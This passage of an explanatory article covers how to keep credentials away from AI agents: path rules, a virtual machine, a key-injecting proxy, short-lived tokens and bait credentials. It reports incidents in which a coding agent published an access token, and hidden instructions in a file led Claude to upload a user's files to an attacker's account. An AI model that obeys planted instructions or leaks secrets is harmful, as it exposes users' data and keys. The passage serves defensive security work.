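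Path rules also have gaps. A shortcut in a permitted folder can point to a forbidden file, so the software has to find out where the shortcut leads before it checks the path. The rules also have to be in force from the start, because a flaw can let a project's own files run code before the user has agreed to trust the project. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws in Claude Code.

A list of forbidden files also fails when somebody saves a key in a file that isn't on it, such as `notes-old.txt`. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, instead runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the user's chosen folder and its own settings folder on the real one. Nobody has to think of every file that might contain a password. But a key inside the chosen folder is still visible, and the limits don't apply to tools the user installs locally, which run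 outside the virtual machine.

No path rule would have helped with Margaret's ticket, because she pasted the key into text that the agent had to read.

Agents can also put secrets where others will find them. The theft at Together AI began when a coding agent working on a public GitHub repository saved an access token there. The token gave access to the private store of prompt samples. A path rule might have kept the token from the agent, and a scanner on outgoing code could have caught it before it reached the repository. Together AI has since tightened its rules for coding agents.

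### Credential injection

With credential injection, the agent can use a key without ever having it. Suppose the support agent needs Margaret's recent payments:

1. The agent writes a request to the billing service with the placeholder `BILLING_KEY` where the key should go.
2. A separate program, called a proxy, intercepts the request and checks that it is going to the billing service.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request.
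4. It removes any copy of the key from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

A proxy can keep the key out of the agent's context, so no filter has to recognise it in text. This works only if the agent has no other way to get the key, such as reading the proxy's files.

The second step limits where the proxy will send the key. Without that limit, an attacker could have the agent send the placeholder to an outside server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key. Salesforce's masking carries a similar risk. The last step covers services that repeat the request in their error messages. The proxy knows the key, so it can search for the exact string, but it would miss an encoded copy.

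A proxy that checks only a request's destination can still let data out. Claude Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Someone showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic now has a proxy that rejects any request without the session's own token. An injecting proxy should therefore refuse keys that it didn't add itself.

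Credential injection also doesn't limit what the agent can do with its access. An attacker who takes over the support agent can't steal the billing key, but may be able to order refunds until somebody notices. Claude Cowork reduces this risk by keeping the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and giving each session a token with narrower permissions. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's login.

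Tokens that expire quickly also help, although attackers can be fast. They took hours to test some of Dragos's keys, but McDaniel cites a case Microsoft observed in which an AI agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data from a cloud vault in about five minutes.

The proxy becomes an attractive target because it holds all the real keys. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attackers who exploited LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, and harvested credentials. Anthropic's experience is also a reason for caution about home-made proxies. The standard software that isolates its agents has been dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself failed.

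Dragos advises developers to plant bait credentials in their own systems and treat any use of one as an incident. A company could put one in a blocked file, one in a log and one in an old support ticket. If someone uses the one from the log, the company learns which rule failed and which real credentials it should replace.
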